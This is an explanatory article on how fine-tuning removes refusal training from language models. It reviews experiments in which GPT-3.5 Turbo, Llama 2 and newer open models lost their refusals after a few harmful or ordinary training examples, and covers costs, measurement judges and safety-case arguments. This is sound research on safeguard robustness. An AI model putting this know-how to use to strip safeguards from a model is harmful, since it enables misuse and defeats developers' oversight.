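# Harmful Fine-Tuning and Safety Claims That Rest on Refusal

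## Refusal, fine-tuning and three kinds of safety claim

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies that release these models usually train them to decline requests that their policies treat as harmful, such as requests for malware, weapon instructions or harassment, and then publish tests in which the models did so. This behaviour is usually called refusal.

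Those tests measure the model as its developer left it. Other people may then train it further, and a little further training can undo refusal. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples and less than $0.20 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. When others can retrain a model, how much we can learn from its developer's finding that "this model refuses harmful requests" depends partly on how refusal gets into a model, who holds the model afterwards, and what the finding is supposed to prove.

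### How a model learns to refuse

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in text that now runs to trillions of tokens. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews research indicating that models pick up most of their core knowledge at this stage. A model fresh from pretraining continues text, which is not the same as following a request. Instruction tuning makes the model much better at following requests by training it on requests paired with good answers. Preference training comes next, most often as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate answers and training makes the kind they favour more likely.

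Refusal comes from the last two stages of training, instruction tuning and preference training. The developer includes harmful requests in the instruction data with polite refusals as the target answers, then rewards refusals over compliance in preference training. Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, one of the two models that Qi and colleagues studied, got its guardrails this way, through instruction tuning and repeated rounds of RLHF on safety data. Neither stage is designed to remove what the model learned in pretraining. A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the pretraining text, but this limits the model's knowledge and is separate from refusal.

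### Fine-tuning and its objective

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, which changes its weights. Businesses use it to specialise a general model for, say, customer service or legal drafting. Qi and colleagues write the procedure down for chat models. Each training example *i* has a system prompt *sᵢ* (standing instructions), a user's message *uᵢ* and a target answer *aᵢ*. With θ for the model's current weights, fine-tuning looks for the change Δθ that solves

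minimise over Δθ:  Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here *p* is the probability that the model, with its changed weights, assigns to the target answer given the two prompts. The negative log turns that probability into a penalty. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Training lowers the total penalty through many small weight adjustments, each computed on a batch of examples, which makes the target answers more likely given the prompts.

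The sum covers only the new examples. It has no term for how the model behaved before, so the objective doesn't penalize a weight change that fits the new answers but also weakens refusals. Whether refusals do weaken has to be tested by experiment. The same formula describes both harmful fine-tuning, which is meant to weaken refusals, and benign fine-tuning, which uses ordinary task data without that aim. It also has the same form as ordinary instruction tuning, one of the methods used to teach models to refuse, so anyone who can fine-tune a model can use that method too.

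In full fine-tuning every weight may change, and for a large model that takes a lot of computing memory. Most people who adapt models on modest hardware use something cheaper, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. Take one of the model's weight matrices, W₀, with *k* rows and *d* columns. LoRA freezes it and adds two thin matrices, A (*r* rows, *d* columns) and B (*k* rows, *r* columns), so that an input *x* produces

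y = W₀x + BAx

Training changes only A and B. The rank *r* is much smaller than *k* or *d*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that in the standard method B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. It also notes that the user can permanently add BA to W₀ after training, which leaves a model with the original shape and speed. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that the method cut the number of trainable parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three.

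LoRA freezes the original weights, but this does little to protect refusals because the adapter's output is added to theirs. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), a review, lists reduced forgetting among LoRA's advantages. However, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, a benchmark of ways to alter models, found harmful LoRA training almost as effective as harmful full fine-tuning.

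### Two routes of release

Outsiders can fine-tune a model in two main ways. They can use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, or a fine-tuning API, which lets customers submit data to train a copy of a model that the provider keeps and hosts. As Qi and colleagues describe the API process, the provider trains privately on the customer's dataset and gives the customer an address to send requests to, and the customer never sees the weights.

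When fine-tuning goes through an API, the provider can see the training data and every later request to the tuned model. It can reject a dataset, mix safety examples into the data, test the tuned model before serving it, filter inputs and outputs, close an account, or withdraw a model. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluation found the update excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version.

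Almost none of this carries over to open weights. A developer can publish a content filter alongside the model, but anyone running the model can switch the filter off, and the developer can neither monitor all the copies centrally nor recall them. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month, whose release OpenAI could not have reversed. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences that act during fine-tuning, or repair a model afterwards, depend on someone controlling the fine-tuning. Only safeguards built into the weights before release are present under both routes, and with open weights they have to work without the others.

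Some services fall between the two. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) describes a cloud company that trains open-weight models on customers' data and gives them the resulting weights to use anywhere. Such an operator could inspect the data, but it can't monitor the model once the customer downloads it, and the original developer may never have been involved.

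OpenAI, whose fine-tuning API supplied much of the early evidence, is also closing that route. On 7 May 2026 it announced that it would end self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability to start new jobs on 2 July 2026, and remaining customers lose it on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft has offered current customers continued training on two models for a while longer, in a Foundry blog post titled *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

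### Inability, propensity and safeguard claims

Safety claims about models come in at least three kinds, and they need different evidence. The example sentences here are invented.

An inability claim is that a model cannot do something harmful, even when someone tries hard to make it: "Even after specialists fine-tuned it for the purpose, the model could not guide a novice through making a nerve agent." A propensity claim is about what a model tends to do under stated conditions: "With its default settings, the released model declined 98 of our 100 requests for malware." A safeguard claim is that measures in or around a model stop harmful use: "Our refusal training and output filters prevent customers from obtaining working malware."

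This division roughly follows the one in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which classifies the structured arguments a developer might use to show that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* distinguishes inability, control (the system can't cause catastrophe given the measures around it) and trustworthiness (it could, but reliably behaves as intended), plus a fourth category for more advanced systems, deference to AI advisers. The fit is imperfect because the paper's control arguments concern restrictions in the system's environment, whereas refusal training acts on the model itself. Refusal training is both a measure against misuse and a behavioural tendency, which is a good part of the reason claims about it shift from one kind to another.

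For an inability argument, Clymer and colleagues require a red team (people who play the attacker) to work out how someone could cause harm with the model if it were unrestricted, for instance released openly, and to design stand-in tasks for those plans. The model must fail the tasks even after fine-tuning meant to make it succeed. The developer must also show that such fine-tuning reliably brings out what a model can do, that the model will stay incapable if someone modifies it while it is in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as the people it imitates. The model's refusals play no part in the argument, since the fine-tuning is meant to get past them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability and that later ones will lose that option as capabilities grow, so more will rest on the other kinds of argument.

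To argue that a model is trustworthy, a developer tests its behaviour in a wide range of circumstances and then argues that this behaviour will persist in use. The second step is harder. Clymer and colleagues point out that users may collectively put more effort into finding weak spots than evaluators did. Retraining is a more drastic change, because the tests were run on a model with different weights. A control argument has to show that users can't evade the safety measures, and when a safeguard is built into open weights, evasion includes retraining.

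Regulators have adopted much the same distinctions. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models that could pose systemic risks, calls for signatories to evaluate capabilities and propensities separately. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives a tendency to hallucinate as an example of a propensity. The Code lists fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests among its safety mitigations. It calls for mitigations to be robust under pressure, explicitly including fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the developer releases the model. It also calls for signatories to name the topics on which they intend a model to refuse when they describe its behaviour. The Code therefore treats refusal both as a description of what the model does and as a safeguard.

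Suppose a model refused 98% of a set of harmful requests. This result supports a propensity claim limited to the tested model and conditions, though even here *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) objects to treating test answers as a measure of how a system will behave across real deployments. The result is incomplete evidence for a safeguard claim until someone has tried to get around the refusals by the means available to users. Hossain and colleagues complain that evaluators often test safety only on the original model, which may make safeguards look more resilient than they are. The result is almost worthless as evidence for an inability claim, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it.

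The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) treats capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may exhibit in completing them. Its evidence of capability includes accuracy on a virology test, where human experts scored 22.0% and the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder scored 25.7%, give or take 8 points. A model that refused such questions would score low even if it could answer them. To allow for this, the EU Code asks signatories to compare the risk with mitigations in place against the risk from the fully elicited model, and to give outside evaluators the version with the fewest mitigations, such as a helpful-only model (one trained to comply with requests that the released version refuses). One also cannot infer safety from general ability, or the reverse, since across the models in *PropensityBench* (2025) the correlation between a general quality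 rating and safe behaviour was only about 0.10.

### How researchers measure refusal

Every measure starts with a list of requests that a model ought to refuse. Qi and colleagues wrote 330, with 30 for each of 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) assembled 313 in six categories after finding older lists repetitive or badly posed. For example, 24 of the 520 requests in the widely used AdvBench are for bomb instructions. Researchers send the requests to the model and pass each reply to an automated judge. The crudest judges search for stock refusal phrases. Others are classifiers, or language models that grade each reply against written criteria.

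The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The harmfulness rate is the share whose replies get the judge's highest harm score. Qi and colleagues use GPT-4 to grade each reply from 1 to 5, and they report the share of fives as the harmfulness rate, along with the average score. The two rates needn't add up to 100%, since a vague or useless reply is neither a refusal nor a five.

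Attack success rate comes from work on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past refusals. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines the common form as the share of requests on which at least one of up to K attempts succeeds. This rate can rise with K even when the model and method stay the same. If each independent attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts.

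Souly and colleagues designed their StrongREJECT score to capture how useful a reply would be to someone with harmful aims. The judge decides whether the model refused and rates the reply from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that doesn't refuse but is wholly vague and unconvincing. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. Souly and colleagues checked the score against the median rating of five hired labellers on 1,361 replies. On average, phrase-matching overstated harm by 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the StrongREJECT judge was off by 0.01. Phrase-matching also ranked the jailbreak methods poorly. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85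 for the StrongREJECT judge, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse.

A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreak methods on three open-weight models with 50 requests each. One method translates requests into languages that are scarce in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when judged by phrase-matching, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a language model applying the StrongREJECT criteria. When they read the 50 replies chosen for one of the models, they found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English. Another method, however, scored higher with the StrongREJECT criteria (37.3%) than with the classifier (zero). The comparison has no human labels for the individual replies, so it can't show which judge was right in each case.

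They also put unaltered requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each, with ordinary randomness in its answers. When the model was asked only once, no judge had counted a success. Over a hundred tries, half of the requests succeeded at least once by the StrongREJECT criteria, though some of the replies were incoherent or off the point. Qi and colleagues had turned the randomness off to make their results steadier. That is sensible for comparing a model before and after training, but it yields only one answer per request, so it can't show how often the model would have answered differently.

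A high harm score can also mislead, because a judge that rates replies as specific and convincing may not check whether they are correct. When Hossain and colleagues searched only for the training run that raised the StrongREJECT score most, Qwen3-8B appeared very harmful, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, had fallen from 59% to 18%. They therefore count a model as successfully altered only if it complies with more harmful requests and largely keeps its general abilities. Their main results include only runs in which the model lost at most a tenth of its original MMLU-Pro score.

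## Experiments that fine-tune on a few harmful examples

The simplest way to test whether refusal survives fine-tuning is to train a model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then count how many different harmful requests it answers. Three groups released such experiments in October 2023. Developers have since replaced all the models involved, so the numbers are out of date. Hossain and colleagues and others still use harmful fine-tuning as a standard test, and it still has some of the weaknesses of the early experiments.

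### Ten examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned one closed model and one open-weight model. They could train GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's API, where the number of epochs (passes through the training data) was the one training setting they controlled. They had direct access to the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat and updated all seven billion, following Meta's published fine-tuning recipe.

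Their training examples came from an existing collection of red-team conversations, in which people had tried to get harmful answers from a model. They took sets of 10, 50 and 100 examples, checked by hand that every example was harmful, and fine-tuned each model on each set for five epochs. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models their 330 test requests, 30 in each of 11 categories of prohibited use, and used GPT-4 to grade the replies.

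| Model and measure | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, average score (1 to 5) | 1.13 | 4.75 | 4.71 | 4.82 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, average score (1 to 5) | 1.06 | 3.58 | 4.52 | 4.54 |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised the number of replies with the top harmfulness score from about 6 to about 293 out of 330, for less than $0.20 in fees. Using more examples added little. The count was six lower with 50 examples than with ten, but that difference probably means nothing.

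Llama 2 lost its refusals more gradually. After ten examples, half of its replies scored a five. The average score was 3.58, so the other half must have averaged about 2.2, and a two on GPT-4's scale means the reply only warns the user or keeps to general information. Llama 2 was therefore fully compliant on some requests and fairly restrained on many others. With 50 examples, the share of fives rose to 80.3%, and it did not rise further with 100.

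Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the ten examples took only five gradient steps (weight updates), one per epoch. Qi and colleagues compare this with the thousands or millions of examples used in safety training, and infer that safety training makes only surface-level changes to a model. The results are good evidence that refusal is easy to undo, but they aren't evidence of what the training changed inside the model. They also don't fully separate the number of examples from the amount of training, because a hundred examples over five epochs involve ten times as many steps as ten examples do. Qi and colleagues did vary the number of epochs for the 100-example set, and found that the result hardly depended on it.

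Fine-tuning on ten examples that contained nothing overtly harmful produced harmfulness rates of 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and up to 72.1% for Llama 2, similar to the rates from overtly harmful examples. A provider therefore can't rely only on screening training data for harmful content.

### What the comparison controls for

A system prompt can change how often a model refuses, even without training. Across the paper's experiments, the original GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate ranged from zero to 5.5%, which Qi and colleagues attribute to different system prompts. They therefore used the same system prompt to train the model and to test it before and after training, so the prompt does not explain the jump in harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

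The main comparison also doesn't show how the retrained models would behave under a different system prompt. This matters for a business that fine-tunes a model and later rewrites its instructions. It matters less for misuse, since someone who wants harmful answers can keep whichever prompt works.

The other main control is that no test request appeared in the training data, so the models can't have scored highly by memorising answers. However, Qi and colleagues took some of the test requests from the same red-team collection that supplied the training examples. The rest came from another published list and from language models, including a GPT-3.5 Turbo that they had already fine-tuned on harmful examples. The experiment therefore shows that the effect spreads to new requests, but it is a weaker test of whether it spreads to new kinds of request.

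The starting rates are near zero partly because of which categories were tested. OpenAI's policy also restricted tailored legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions, but Qi and colleagues excluded these after finding that OpenAI's models mostly complied with such requests. That is reasonable for testing whether refusals disappear, since the model has to refuse initially, but it means the 1.8% starting rate isn't an estimate of how often GPT-3.5 Turbo broke OpenAI's policy.

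In the same paper, fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened refusals by much less, so most of the effect probably comes from what the harmful examples contained rather than from further training itself.

### Unseen categories and a larger model

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test of generalisation. They fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models from five organisations, each with 7 to 13 billion weights, on 100 harmful examples, which they report takes no more than an hour of GPU time. The 200 test questions came from three categories they had excluded from training: illegal activity, hate speech and malware.

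Before fine-tuning, the models answered between 0% (both Llama 2 models) and 25.5% (Falcon-7B-Instruct) of the questions. Afterwards, all eight answered between 98.0% and 99.5%. The amounts of safety data that Yang and colleagues report for some developers range from 70,000 to 200,000 examples, and the amount made no visible difference to the outcome. But every model ended so close to 100% that the test could not have shown a difference if there was one.

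Llama-2-13B-Chat answered 93.0% of the questions after fine-tuning on 50 examples, 99.5% after 100, and all of them after 500 and after 2,000.

Both teams trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Yang and colleagues reported that 98.5% of the model's replies weren't refusals, while Qi and colleagues reported that 80.0% got the highest harm score. Much of the gap may come from this difference in measures. When two people graded the 13B model's answers for Yang and colleagues, 76% got the top grade for harm and another 18% got the grade below. The 76% is close to Qi and colleagues' 80.0%, though this may be partly luck because the graders, questions and models differed. The training runs also differed, so it's hard to say exactly how much of the gap is due to the measure.

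The counting was fairly careful. Yang and colleagues noticed that a model would sometimes open with a refusal and then answer anyway, so after filtering for stock phrases they read the remaining replies by hand. They also averaged over three rounds of answers.

The training examples were all single exchanges in English, but the effect also carried over to longer conversations and other languages. Of 30 longer test conversations, 28 still had unsafe replies at the second turn, and the success rate fell only slightly by the fourth. Llama-2-13B-Chat went from answering 19.5% of the questions in Chinese to 98.5%, and from 19.0% to 92.5% in French. Before fine-tuning, the same model had answered none of the questions in English, so its refusals were already less reliable in Chinese and French.

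Yang and colleagues lacked the hardware to fine-tune the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned it on a single GPU with a compressed form of LoRA, for less than $200 including generating the training data. On 783 harmful requests in seven categories, the original model refused 744 (95%) and the fine-tuned model refused 5 (0.6%). The fine-tuned model also refused 5 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a public list. They report that the method also worked on the smaller Llama 2 models and on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

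Lermen and colleagues tested whether a simple prompt trick could already defeat a model's refusals, in which case fine-tuning would add little to the risk. With the trick, the unmodified Llama 2-Chat models still refused 35% to 55% of the AdvBench requests, while the retrained 7B and 70B models refused none. A more skilled jailbreaker might have narrowed the difference, but a modest amount of training removed refusals that easy prompting didn't.

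They also counted refusals conservatively. On their own list, they checked the retrained 70B model's responses with both phrase-matching and a human reader, and kept whichever count of refusals was higher. Adding 103 requests about copyright, a category missing from the training data, raised the refusal rate over all 886 requests to only 1.9%.

Two features of the study make it harder to judge. GPT-4 wrote ten requests from each hand-written one, so many are near-variants and there are fewer independent tests than the total suggests. Lermen and colleagues also chose not to publish the retrained weights, the dataset or the exact method. That was a sensible precaution, but anyone who wants to check the result has to rebuild the experiment.

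The three budgets aren't directly comparable, because the $200 ceiling covers data as well as computing, for a model ten times the size of the Llama that Qi and colleagues trained. Still, the figures fit poorly with one conclusion of a 2026 review. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* covers these studies, along with Zhan and colleagues' removal of GPT-4's protections through OpenAI's API, and concludes that safety removal is "far cheaper" when the weights are public. The cheapest result here, at under $0.20, was on a closed model. The review's point about reversibility is better supported. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publication, and OpenAI could change its API in response, while Meta couldn't take back Llama 2.

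### What a high harmfulness rate leaves open

Qi and colleagues' main results depend on the accuracy of GPT-4's grades. To check them, four members of the team graded 500 replies from the original and retrained versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, chosen to cover all five scores equally. They used the first 100 to resolve disagreements among themselves, then split the other 400 between them and compared their grades with GPT-4's. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.54 for the exact grade and 0.79 when they reduced the scale to harmful or not harmful. The rank correlation was 0.84.

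GPT-4 therefore ranked replies in roughly the same order as people did and usually agreed with them on which were harmful. Its agreement on exact grades was only moderate, and the harmfulness rate depends on one grade, the five. The large jumps in that rate are therefore more trustworthy than differences of a few points. The check was also limited because the human graders belonged to the team that ran the experiment and the sample contained no replies from Llama 2.

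The measured size of the effect can vary greatly with the choice of judge. Three off-the-shelf content filters flagged at most 10.3% of the retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies, while GPT-4 scored up to 91.8% of them a five. Phrase-matching came much closer to GPT-4: its rate rose from under 5% for the original model to 77.0% after ten examples and 90.9% after a hundred. The filters look mainly for abusive or explicit language, which a politely worded plan for fraud doesn't contain. All five measures rose after training, so the direction of the effect is clear.

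Even a correct score of five means only that the reply carried out a request the policy forbids, so a reply giving tailored financial advice counts as much towards the rate as one containing malware. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their assessment does not consider how severe, realistic or practical the harm would be, and they think judging this would take expertise in each domain. Lermen and colleagues cite early studies by OpenAI and the research institute RAND on biological misuse, and accept that the models of the time posed limited risk, but they worried about more capable successors. The retrained models kept most of their general ability, so their answers could be useful to someone, but none of the three experiments measured whether they would be.

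### Newer open models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats as established that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. It adds that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove them, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. The 2023 experiments support the first claim for models that are now three years old, but the evidence for current models is more uneven.

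The cost of removing safety training had fallen steeply by 2024. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing it from the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 in five minutes on one GPU, for less than $0.50. The 70-billion-weight version took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. Lermen and colleagues had a budget of up to $200 the year before, although that also covered data. *Badllama 3* estimates that the computing time needed fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Once someone has done the training, they can share the result as an add-on file of under 100 megabytes, which others can attach to their own copy of the model without paying for the training themselves.

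Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, report before-and-after figures in much the same form as the 2023 ones. They fine-tuned five small open-weight models on harmful data: two from Meta's Llama 3 series, two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Before fine-tuning, the models complied with between 0.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 8.7% (the smallest Qwen2.5) of harmful requests. Afterwards, all five complied with between 96.3% and 97.3%.

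The caption for these results mentions 300 examples but doesn't make clear whether these are the training set, the test set or both. If the two overlapped, memorised answers could account for some of the near-total compliance. Tests on other lists of requests partly address this concern. On a harm score from 0 to 1, the retrained models averaged 0.85 and 0.75 on two widely used lists of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, against 0.83 on the original list. On two others, BeaverTails and PROBE-Bench, they averaged 0.41 and 0.31. The effect clearly spread beyond one list, but the averages don't show whether the lower scores reflect milder requests or refusals that survived.

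Goel and colleagues used plain fine-tuning as a baseline for testing a defence. They trained for 20 epochs, four times as many as Qi and colleagues, so their result is a poor guide to the minimum training needed. Their models date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion weights, so the experiment is a repeat on newer small models and gives little evidence about the largest ones.

*Fool's Gold* (2026), a study of another defence, offers a different sort of evidence on more current models. These include Qwen3.5 at three sizes up to 122 billion weights, the newer Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Z.ai, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 4. Before any defence training, each model had to pass a preregistered screen. After the model's refusals were removed, a judge had to find enough true content in its harmful answers to clear a threshold, so a model that complied with fluent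 but false answers would fail. But the refusals were not removed by fine-tuning on a few examples, and the screen gives no refusal rate to compare with the earlier ones. The study included only models that passed, so its list of models can't show how often removal fails.

Evaluators have also tested the largest open-weight models from China. *Illusory Safety* (2025), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports on red-teaming DeepSeek R1 and the strongest fine-tunable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an independent evaluation from April 2026 of Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Researchers at Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and elsewhere found that the model had dual-use capabilities similar to those of GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5,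 but refused significantly fewer requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They also ran a fine-tuning experiment with less than $500 of computing.

This account is secondhand, but it affects how to read before-and-after comparisons. A model that refuses less to begin with has fewer refusals to lose, so fine-tuning will seem to damage it less even if it ends up as compliant as a stricter model would. The refusal rate after fine-tuning is therefore more useful than the change in that rate for comparing models that other people can retrain.

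Moonshot has since moved on to Kimi K3, whose weights it published on 27 July 2026. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the model as Moonshot released it, in two set-ups. One used Moonshot's own servers with the reasoning mode and the provider's filter on, and the other ran the official weights on a third party's servers with both off. Because the set-ups differ in several ways, we couldn't tell which change caused a difference in results.

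The trade outlet Forkast cites earlier research to suggest that a little fine-tuning would remove whatever restraint K3 has. This is probably right, given the results since 2023, but it extrapolates from other models. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up about 1.56 terabytes. That is about 45 times the minimum memory that Lermen and colleagues gave for a 70-billion-weight model in its most compressed form, so one rented GPU would no longer be enough. The K2.5 experiment suggests that the extra hardware raises the cost without making it prohibitive.

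## Experiments that fine-tune on ordinary data

Most people who fine-tune a model want it to do a particular task better and aren't thinking about its refusals. If ordinary training weakens refusals anyway, a developer's refusal figures for the original model may not apply to fine-tuned versions, even ones that nobody has tried to abuse. Qi and colleagues give the example of someone who fine-tunes a chatbot to tutor high-school students, trusts the original safety training, and ends up with a tutor that produces harmful content.

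### One epoch on standard datasets

To test this, they fine-tuned the same two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on benign data. Two of the datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, are public collections of general instructions with helpful answers. The third, LLaVA-Instruct, pairs instructions with images, so they used it only on Llama 2, to which they attached an image encoder. Each run lasted one epoch. For Llama 2, they used the officially recommended batch size and learning rate (which scales each weight adjustment).

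The test again used 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 graded the replies. The counts below are of replies that got the top harm score, calculated from the published rates.

| Model and dataset | Before | After | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 18 (5.5%) | 105 (31.8%) | 1.29 to 2.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 15 (4.5%) | 79 (23.9%) | 1.25 to 2.11 |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 1 (0.3%) | 53 (16.1%) | 1.05 to 1.79 |
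| Llama 2, Dolly | 2 (0.6%) | 40 (12.1%) | 1.05 to 1.61 |
| Llama 2, LLaVA-Instruct | 0 (0%) | 62 (18.8%) | 1.05 to 1.95 |

Refusals weakened in all five runs, though fine-tuning Llama 2 on roughly 50,000 ordinary Alpaca examples produced only 53 harmful replies (those scored 5), compared with about 264 after fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples. The other 277 replies from the Alpaca run must have averaged about 1.2, on a scale where 1 means harmless, so most refusals survived more or less intact and a minority failed completely.

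On every dataset, both models did consistently worse on requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on the other categories. With 30 requests per category, any single figure is unreliable, but the pattern recurred in all five runs. Checking only the overall rate could miss that a model has mostly stopped refusing one kind of request.

Qi and colleagues didn't measure whether fine-tuning made their models better at anything, which makes their experiment weaker evidence about real use. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the Llama 2 run on Alpaca and found that the model got no better at following instructions, so a business would have had little reason to deploy it. Experiments in which fine-tuning did help with the task are better evidence, and in these the drop in refusals of harmful requests depended heavily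 on how the models were trained.

### Which examples do the damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the harmless examples that weaken refusals most. They ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by how closely the model's internal response to each one resembled its response to known harmful examples. Then they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on the top 100 and tested it on the 520 requests in AdvBench. Their judge, GPT-3.5, scored vague and repetitive replies more strictly than Qi and colleagues' judge did.

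Before training, the model gave no replies with the top harm score. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, it gave them to 13.0% of requests. When it was trained on the 100 selected examples instead, the rate was 71.0%, slightly higher than the 65.8% produced by 100 openly harmful examples. For Dolly, the rate rose from 8.2% with random examples to 53.3% with the more effective of two ranking methods. These are averages over five runs. The 100 Alpaca examples ranked lowest by one method produced a rate of only 3.8%.

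The 71.0% is close to a worst case for ordinary-looking data. He and colleagues needed the model's weights and a set of harmful examples to select the data, so nobody would assemble that dataset by accident. But many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or maths problems, and a random sample of maths data did more damage than a random sample of general instructions. A company that fine-tunes a model on maths problems for ordinary reasons might therefore weaken its refusals more than one that uses a mixed dataset.

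Some datasets seem to do almost no damage. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on Orca, another instruction dataset. With 15,000 training examples, the model complied with none of the harmful requests, and with 50,000 it complied with 0.19%. Plain fine-tuning on Dolly and Alpaca led to compliance rates of 15.96% and 18.46% in the same tests. The Orca models also did better than the Dolly model on a general test of instruction-following. Orca resembled a public safety dataset more than the others did, but the similarity was tiny, and Kim and colleagues doubt that it explains the difference.

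The answers in the training data seem to affect safety more than further training itself does. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones that Llama-3.2-1B wrote, then fine-tuned that same model on them. It complied with far fewer harmful requests than when they trained it on the original answers. When trained on its own answers to the Dolly questions, it was slightly safer after one epoch than before fine-tuning, but slightly less safe by the end.

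### Learning rate and batch size

Qi and colleagues also varied the training settings when fine-tuning Llama 2 on Alpaca. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Training for more epochs didn't reliably weaken it further, and the researchers suspect that an overtrained model gets worse at answering anything, including harmful requests.

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training choices cause much of the loss of safety that others had attributed to fine-tuning itself. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and number of batches pooled before each weight update, and scored replies to AdvBench by phrase-matching. For Llama 2, the best settings cut the number of compliant replies out of 520 from 83 to 24 after fine-tuning on Dolly, and from 96 to 42 on Alpaca. Instruction-following improved slightly on Dolly and got slightly worse on Alpaca.

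They also tried keeping a running average of the weights during training:

θ̄ₜ = η θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − η) θₜ

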